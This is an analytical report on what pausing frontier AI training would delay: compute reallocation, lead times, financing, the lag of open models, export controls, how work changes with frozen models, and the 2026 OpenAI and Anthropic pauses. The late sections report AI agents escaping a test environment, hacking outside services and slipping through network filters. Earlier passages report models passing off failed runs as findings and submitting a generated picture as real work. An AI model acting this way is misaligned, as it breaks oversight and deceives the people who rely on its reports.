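During a training pause, a developer could use its idle research chips to serve customers. If inference normally uses a share s of the developer's chips, using all of them for inference multiplies the number of model-hours (one copy of a model running for an hour) by 1/s.

In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research (including training) and inference. The research half of its end-of-year total comes to 870,000 H100-equivalents, or about 21 million chip-hours a day. Moving all of those chips to inference would add 21 million model-hours a day if each chip ran one copy of a model, or 250 million if each ran twelve. The figure of twelve comes from an estimate quoted in *Counting AGIs*, that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it at ten words a second each. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips, so each chip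 would run 12 copies. Agents that work on long tasks need more memory, and estimates of how many could run vary widely. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier agents at once.

OpenAI's output would double, but only once, whatever the number of copies. Its computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so this gain equals about six months of normal growth. Customers would probably buy the extra model-hours, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. But the best results would improve only a little, because scores from repeated attempts rise with each tenfold increase in computation, and this increase is only twofold.

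A pretraining pause would free fewer chips, because most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the paused runs had used a fifth of the research compute, they would have occupied a tenth of the company's chips, and moving those chips to inference would increase its model-hours by only 20 percent.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, suggests using the same shift to enforce a pause. The US government could require companies to spend all their compute on outside customers, with auditors checking where it goes. The AI Futures Project sees two main weaknesses in this plan. Companies might generate training data in advance and save it for later, and their engineers would keep making inference more efficient, which would add to the model-hours for as long as the pause lasted.

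### Bigger projects take longer

Developers would also receive chips they had ordered before a halt, unless the rule stopped deliveries. How long this would go on depends on lead times, the delay between planning a project and using it. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated them for each scale of investment by a single developer:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
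| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, which should slow growth because investors expand in steps. On the old trend, a developer would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch AI adjusted that date to about 2035, but thought the delay might be smaller because determined companies can build faster. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

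The leading developers have not slowed down so far. The forecast assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, based on its spending. Epoch AI has since found that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, estimated that the record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, though he expected a lull before any site meaningfully overtook the largest.

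Across the industry as a whole, the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a gap between two generations of Nvidia chips.

The leading developers have been able to outpace the industry because they started with a small share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that they will have about 80 percent within five years if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. The longest lead times in the table are for new chip factories, and they apply at a scale that no developer has yet reached. But memory chips were already in very short supply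 by late 2025. The lead-times argument therefore looks more premature than wrong, and its real test will probably come near the end of the decade.

### If investors pull back

Funding could limit the construction of data centres before factory capacity does. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that the five big American companies that build most of the data centres have been raising their investment by about 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations has grown by 23 percent. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Further growth increasingly depends on lenders and shareholders.

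24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026. According to Reuters, investors doubted the returns on AI spending and the financing behind it, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

None of this gives anyone a reason to switch off a working chip. According to Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even an owner who never expects to recover the $38 billion does better by running the chips, as long as customers pay more than the operating costs.

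Contracts protect some of the chips that have not yet arrived. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of Google's chips without paying for them up front. Investors committed $34.5 billion, in about 16 stages and mostly by summer 2027, to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stopped paying, the chip supplier Broadcom could take over the lease or have the machines sold, and it has promised to cover most of the lenders' remaining losses. If Anthropic failed, the chips would therefore go to another user. Epoch AI concluded in August, before shares fell, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The risk now lies mostly with deals that nobody has signed yet. Broadcom and its partners hoped to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028.

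The world's total AI computing power would keep growing for some time even if spending on chips slumped for years. Suppose that total grew 2.6-fold in the past year. Chips added during the year would then provide 62 percent of it. The computing power a dollar buys has been rising about 30 percent a year, so the same spending next year would add computing power equal to 80 percent of today's total. The table continues this calculation, ignoring chips that wear out and counting today's total as 1.

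| Yearly spending on new chips | Stock after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops completely | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Halves, then stays there | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Stays at today's level | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Grows enough to continue the trend | 2.6 | 6.8 | 17.6 |

These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Constant spending would still quadruple the stock in three years. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* collects forecasts close to that case, in which investment rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays roughly level until 2030. A crash like the one investors fear would slow AI considerably compared with the trend. Compute would stop growing only if spending fell almost to the cost of replacing worn-out chips. That would probably take a ban or a war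 over Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all of the leading chips.

### How methods and models spread

Other developers can learn a leader's methods by reading its published papers or hiring people who worked there. Restricting future training runs would not take away what those people know. Developers can also download open-weight models, pay to use a closed model and distil it by training their own model on its outputs, or steal the closed model's weights or code.

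A halt would affect these routes differently. Followers would learn less from papers and new recruits over time, since the leader would be discovering less. Distillation would keep working until the follower's model was about as good as the one it copied. A thief could take only what the leader had already built.

Releasing a model's weights is the hardest step to reverse, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have saved. Some of these models can be used to do serious damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. During a pause in training, anyone who had downloaded such a model could still use it. They could also train it further, so a rule against all training would have to cover many people outside the large companies,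 at least those with enough chips to matter.

### How far behind the open models are

The gap between open and closed models roughly indicates how quickly new abilities spread beyond their developers' control. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On its general index, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026.

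Two other analyses help explain the spread. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning developers can't see the questions. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares each record-setting open model with the first closed model to reach the same score on a public index. That gap ranged from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024.

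| Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Timing explains part of this. A measurement taken just after a strong open model comes out shows the gap at its narrowest, while an average includes the months when closed models pull ahead again. Developers can also train for public tests, deliberately or not, which seems to help followers more than leaders, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how well open models handle unfamiliar work. All the measures leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released, so the gap between what those companies have and what anyone can download is larger than they show.

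The lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves, because it is the gap in ability divided by the pace of progress. The average gap on Epoch AI's index is 8 points, which the best models used to take a year to gain and now gain in about six months. The same gap now equals fewer months, so the fall in the lag from ten months to three overstates how much the followers have gained. If the leaders stopped, the followers would still have 8 points to make up, and how long that took would depend on their own speed.

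### Export controls as an experiment

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have worked for four years with fewer and worse chips than their American rivals, an unplanned test of AI development under restricted compute. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, then partly loosened them later that year. In 2026 it began allowing sales of leading chips in return for a 25 percent payment to the US Treasury, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*.

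The restriction has been severe. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, and that it gets nearly 3 times as much computing power from each unit of memory in 2026 and will get 9 times as much in 2028. Multiplying these estimates puts Nvidia's output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

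*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, published in March 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, forecast that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips by controls like these would pay about ten times as much for the same training. If better algorithms stayed widely available, such developers would be two to three years behind the frontier. CNAS thought software efficiency doubled every eight or nine months, and at that rate a tenfold handicap takes a little over two years to overcome.

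By late 2026 Chinese developers were doing much better than that. Even the longest lag in the table is less than a year. CNAS was right that controls would slow the spread of AI without stopping it, but it overestimated the delay, for at least two reasons.

CNAS had assumed that export controls would be as effective as possible, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Of 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built on their own by 2025, 20 ran on Nvidia chips that they had imported, stockpiled or smuggled, and two ran on Chinese chips. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips in April 2026. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei's chips for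 some of the model's training, but Huawei didn't specify which stage.

Methods probably also improved faster than CNAS assumed. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, Ho's best guess with post-training included, a developer can overcome a tenfold handicap in one year instead of two. CNAS had warned that the spread would slow if leading companies kept their methods to themselves. Those companies have since published less, but their competitors have stayed close behind.

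A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers have had access to methods almost as good as those of American developers. Redwood Research expected effective compute at the frontier to grow about 16-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with equally good methods and a seventh to a tenth of the compute would be eight to ten months behind. The private benchmarks show a lag in the same range. The close match is partly luck, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest training runs, and the growth rate is uncertain. But if Chinese methods were far behind, the lag should be much longer.

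This gives some support to the view that progress would survive a shortage of chips, but China's compute was not flat. Its chip supply was small but kept growing. It could soon grow faster, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers also had American models to learn from the whole time.

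### Catching up and moving ahead

The main objection to drawing strong conclusions from China's record is that copying a leader is easier than leading, so followers might slow down sharply without anyone to follow. The history of reasoning models fits this objection. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released an open reasoning model, R1, four months later. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that after 11 months, no open model had fully caught up with o1 on the tasks it examined, while OpenAI had moved on to o3. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes these models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

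In its case for slowing American companies, the AI Futures Project answers the common objection that China would overtake them. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms, so a slower United States would leave Chinese companies with less to copy and steal. It puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. That would mean Chinese developers advancing at between a third and two-thirds of the frontier's current pace during that year. The project doesn't measure how much of China's progress depends on copying, so its one-year estimate is an informed guess.

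It also covers only the easier part, in which Chinese developers would still have better American models to learn from. Going further would depend on their own inventions, and they clearly have some. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way to sharply cut the memory a model needs to generate text, and a less compute-intensive algorithm for reinforcement learning that researchers elsewhere soon adopted. R1 is hard to explain as a plain copy, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users. Knowing that reasoning models worked helped DeepSeek, but its researchers still had to find a training method. Scarcity may encourage this sort of work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links China's chip shortage to models that need less computation.

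These inventions mostly reduce the computing resources needed to reach a given level of ability. They are weak evidence that a follower could open up a new kind of capability, as OpenAI did with o1, but stronger evidence that progress could continue on a limited supply of chips, where better methods matter most. A halt only in the United States would therefore probably hold back the world's best models for about a year, after which Chinese developers would go on improving them, more slowly than American companies do now.

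The effect of a slowdown also depends on how much China could steal. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government, so China might get a model built in a race almost as soon as it was finished. The group argues that if companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States could end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous levels of capability than if it had kept racing.

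## How far work would change if models stopped improving

If no stronger models arrived, firms could still spend years adopting the existing ones. How much this would change work depends on what those models can do in an ordinary office, and people who use them every day disagree about that.

### The dispute over task data

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken said that even if AI progress stalled completely, people should expect AI to take over white-collar tasks within five years. His colleague Sholto Douglas agreed, saying that "the current suite of algorithms are sufficient" if developers had enough of the right data.

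They argued from the recent success of reinforcement learning, which had produced expert-level results wherever models got a clear signal of whether they had succeeded. Douglas thought this had been conclusively demonstrated only in competitive programming and mathematics so far, but he saw nothing in the algorithm that confined it to them. Office work also provides such signals (a website either stays up or goes down, for example), and a model could learn enough from recordings of people's screens to start earning rewards. They added that firms pay so much in white-collar salaries that it would be worth teaching models every task separately, even by hand.

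In this argument, "stalled" means that researchers stop finding better algorithms but developers keep training models on new data. A pretraining pause would still allow that training. Under a training pause, nobody could teach the models a new task this way, so Bricken's forecast doesn't cover what frozen models would do.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can.) He had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and he rated the results five out of ten. A human editor improves over months by noticing what the audience likes and examining her own mistakes, while a model can pick up a user's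 taste during a session but loses it when the session ends. Patel compares writing better instructions for the model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes.

Patel thinks more task data would not fix this. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. But her lab prepares its slides in its own way, and Patel thinks a custom training pipeline for one small part of one lab's work would not be worth building. He says every job contains many such tasks, which change from day to day.

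Whether it pays to train a model on a task therefore depends largely on how many people do that task. Suppose the training costs $1 million and saves $1,000 a year for each worker who does the task. If 100,000 bookkeepers do it, the savings cover the cost in four days. If five biologists do it, that takes 200 years. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bricken's argument is strong for common tasks and weak for rare ones. Nobody has measured how much white-collar work falls into each group, and cheaper training would strengthen Bricken's argument by making more tasks worth training for.

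In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Mowshowitz replied to Patel that even models stuck at the level of 2025 would transform the economy, because people would build their work around what the models could do. He also pointed out that firms spend heavily on training people, some of whom aren't profitable for years. Few firms would put that much work into an AI system while better models keep arriving, but it would become worthwhile if progress stalled. This is a good reason to expect more from frozen models than anyone gets from them today, though the small gains from later harnesses suggest that effort alone may add little.

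Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose reply Mowshowitz reprinted, partly agreed with Patel. He also thought massive automation of white-collar work was unlikely without further progress. But he thought a little extra training would solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that models usually fail because they are bad at acting on their own or get confused. If Greenblatt is right, learning on the job matters less than Patel thought, but a stall would leave these other weaknesses in place too.

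Patel has since changed his mind about the future of AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he wrote that he now expects superintelligence by 2030 because AI will take over AI research. But eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He said such a system can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't work as his video editor.

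Bricken's five-year period ends in 2030. Models have kept improving since he spoke, so even if AI takes over most office tasks by then, that won't show what it could have done if models had stopped improving.

### What current models get wrong at work

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a November round with newer models and reports about 82 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two score about the same on Epoch AI's general index. None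 of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

A model that meets 65 percent of the requirements may have done less than 65 percent of the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hard ones. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of the house style but still put so much into a chart that readers would have struggled to follow it. Hong and colleagues say that a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work in the test.

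The November models had similar weaknesses. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. Hong found that they also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes self-checking a less promising way to make a frozen model reliable.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in areas such as 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose in less than a year from 2.5 percent of projects to 15.8 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Newer models would probably do better.

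Part of that rise came from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models stronger harnesses, up to 24 hours per project, and a critic agent that reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Frozen models could have benefited from all of these additions. Most projects still failed, and GPT-5.5 hid a crude 3D model of a bathroom by submitting a picture from an image generator instead of a real rendering.

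These success rates matter so much because people have to check the work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and checking an AI's draft takes 15 minutes. If the draft is acceptable with probability q, and the worker starts again whenever it isn't, the expected time in minutes is

15 + 60 × (1 − q)

If 50 percent of a model's drafts are usable, AI saves a quarter of the time a task takes, and at 90 percent it saves 65 percent. Below 25 percent, AI would waste time if bad drafts were useless, but workers can often rescue part of one, so real savings start at a lower rate. The largest gain comes at the highest rates, when people trust the model enough to stop checking its work. If models stopped improving just short of that point, people would miss most of the gain.

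Both tests use demanding work, since Epoch AI employs specialist researchers and freelance clients usually want a finished product. Models probably do better at routine office tasks. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), whose estimate of ten years of disruption assumed no new models, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which the computer is only part of the work.

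### Why factories took forty years to electrify

People who expect slow adoption usually have a historical case in mind. The best known comes from the economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which examines why electricity took so long to raise American productivity much. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't reach about half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity began to grow rapidly in the 1920s, four decades after the power stations opened.

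A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. Many owners who bought electric motors replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant designing a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still ran. David credited the spread of these smaller motors with about half of the speedup in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

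Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this pattern into a general theory in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves five from production to redesigning how the firm uses AI. Output falls by about 5 percent while payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls. The five are building something valuable, but accountants don't record a better way of working as an asset. Later the new methods raise output with no matching investment in the books, so measured productivity rises faster than it should. Plotted over time, the dip and the later rise look like a J. When they corrected American data for unrecorded investment in computers and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

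If AI follows the same curve, weak productivity figures today could be followed by large gains, even if models never improve. But weak figures are just as compatible with small gains, because measured productivity also falls when a firm wastes effort on a useless technology.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides AI progress into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods and make models more capable, companies turn the models into applications, and then people and organisations adopt the applications and change their habits, rules and laws around them. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to show that it is safe, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff, and a better model does little to speed up most of this.

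Narayanan defended this view again in July 2026 in *What will be left for us to work on?*, arguing that it holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He does expect future jobs to be radically different. His argument implies that without new models, work would still change a lot, but slowly.

Electrification is weaker evidence for the claim about adoption than it seems, because motors got better and electricity got cheaper during those forty years, and factory owners were partly waiting for that. The history shows that adoption can lag far behind an invention, but not how far adoption would have gone with the motors of 1882.

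### Chatbots spread faster than motors

AI is also easier to start using than electricity was. A factory owner had to buy motors and rearrange a building, while an office worker needs only a web browser. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that almost 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. The internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it became a mass-market product. Unlike motors, models can also help with their own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects them to a firm's records.

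Most of this early use was shallow. In later survey work, the same economists estimated that generative AI saved about 1.4 percent of all working hours in late 2024. Businesses also adopted AI more slowly than their employees. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. Workers can type questions into a chatbot without their employer reorganising anything, which probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys.

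Use seems to have deepened since. In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported a survey in which one in five American workers said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor. Delegating such work is a deeper use of AI than asking it to reword an email, but the figure doesn't measure how much of their work these people delegate.

Productivity studies find clear gains in particular jobs. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most. The assistant ran on an early OpenAI model, far weaker than those a firm would choose now, so a model can be valuable without further improvement once a company fits it to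 a suitable job.

Effects on whole labour markets are harder to find. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official pay records. Chatbots saved users about 3 percent of their time, but the study found no effect on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that, from late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13 percent relative to that of workers in less exposed ones.

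The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours. Both come from 2025 or earlier, when models were much weaker and agents could do little on their own. The customer-support study is the most useful guide to a stall because it follows one tool in one job. Most of the benefit there arrived within a few months. Whole firms would take longer to reorganise, so if models stopped improving today, much of the 2026 models' effect on work would probably still be to come.

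### Economic forecasts with and without better models

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known forecast that allows for little further improvement in AI. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. His method is to multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He took about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and assumed that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. With an average saving of 14.4 percent of costs, the gain is

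0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over a whole decade. All of these numbers rest on early studies of weak models. If today's models doubled each of the three factors, the gain would be eight times as large, or about 5 percent.

Anthropic also held capability fixed and got a far higher figure. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), its researchers had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken people without help. Claude put the average time saving at about 80 percent. The researchers calculated that if the whole American economy adopted 2025 models over ten years, labour productivity would grow 1.8 percentage points a year faster, adding about 20 percent in total. Anthropic sells these models, and the estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation ends. The Epoch AI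 results suggest that this time can be substantial.

The estimates of 0.66 and 20 percent differ partly because one measures total factor productivity and the other labour productivity, but mostly because economists disagree about how many tasks AI can already help with and how much time it saves on them. So even economists who assume that AI stops improving can disagree about whether its effect would be barely noticeable or larger than a normal decade of productivity growth.

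In GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, AI keeps improving. Investment pays for the computation to train and run more capable AI, which automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. This loop can speed up growth. If training stopped, firms could still buy more chips to run the same AI models, but AI would not learn to do any new kinds of task. Adoption would raise output over some years, and then growth would fall back towards its old rate.

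None of these figures translates directly into jobs. If AI took over a quarter of the tasks in every office job, some employers would cut staff and others would have the same people do more. Patel's 25 percent refers to employment and Bricken's forecast to tasks, so both could be right if workers moved to the remaining tasks.

### Unused ability or too little ability

AI has changed work slowly, perhaps because models can already do much more than firms use them for. If so, work would keep changing long after models stopped improving. If the models instead aren't good enough yet, change would fade soon after a halt.

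Patel holds the second view and dismisses talk of slow adoption as "cope". He argues that companies hire people all the time and that skilled immigrants fit into an economy almost immediately. A model as capable as a good employee would be even easier to take on, since it could read all of a firm's files and messages in minutes. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies' revenue is a tiny fraction of that. Patel takes this as proof that their models can't do the same work.

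The argument from hiring is persuasive for whole jobs but weaker for tasks, because handing over part of a job often means redesigning the rest, as factory owners found. Employers also can't hold a model responsible for a mistake the way they can a person. Revenue is a poor measure in any case, because prices are falling so fast that customers may get a lot of value that never appears in the developers' accounts.

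Tests that remove the obstacles to adoption are better evidence. In the Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's test, no regulator, reluctant manager or outdated computer system stood in the way, and the models still failed at most of the work. This suggests that they lacked the ability, at least for complete pieces of professional work. A task that Epoch AI dropped from its test also supports this explanation. Hong and colleagues report that once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, the staff began to automate that step in their daily work. But a small group that studies AI for a living is likely to adopt it much faster than a bank or a hospital, where ability may go unused for years.

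To tell the explanations apart in the wider economy, researchers would have to hold the model fixed. They could follow firms that keep using the same model and measure output per worker every year. Steady gains would be evidence of unused ability, while gains that came only with each new model would be evidence that ability was the limit. Researchers could also compare new firms with old ones. If reorganisation is the main obstacle, start-ups that design their work around AI should do much better than established competitors that use the same model. Few customers now keep a model long enough for the first study. During a long training pause they would have nothing better to switch to, and researchers should be able to tell from productivity figures within two or three years whether Patel or Mowshowitz was closer to the truth.

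## What a pause in training delays, and whether progress catches up afterwards

OpenAI and Anthropic both deliberately paused some of their training in 2026. Each pause covered one company's newest models for days or weeks, while its products and much of its research continued.

### What the two companies stopped

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release stayed paused for two weeks. OpenAI announced the pause on August 18. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest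 planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold then, while smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited another reason for caution: early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI then restricted work on Astra, but most of Astra's chips moved to other models within a week. Figures from Help Net Security imply that the total number of chips in use fell by only about 2 percent.

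The September pause went further. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to look up information found a gap in the network filters of its training environment and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI pauses frontier model training again") that OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and developers' paid access continued. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on October 1, eleven days after the incident. The company also abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and planned a new one, which delayed that model by more than eleven days.

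During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A delayed release keeps a model from customers, but the company that built it still has the model's capabilities.

Anthropic's delay is longer but narrower. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January and would postpone it again if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (AiSeek, 2026) notes that smaller research projects continue. But the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next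 frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Moving them could slow its research more than the delay does. Anthropic had already frozen some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training after security incidents in the summer.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Nearest kind of slowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, products | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | Training pause, but only for part of post-training |
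| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Products | 11 days | Training pause, but only for the top models |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Other research, products | At least six weeks | Pretraining pause |

None of these froze research or stopped the growth of compute. They were also too short to show up in published measures of capability. If time horizons double every four months, eleven days of lost progress would shorten them by about 6 percent, far less than the error in any single estimate.

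Some readers doubt that Anthropic's delay is a pause. One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining a set of models and be spending the next weeks on post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Anthropic has not published its training schedule in enough detail to rule this out. But the transfer of staff makes it less likely, because a company that was only between training runs would have little reason to take people off reinforcement learning.

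### Why a six-week delay may cost only days

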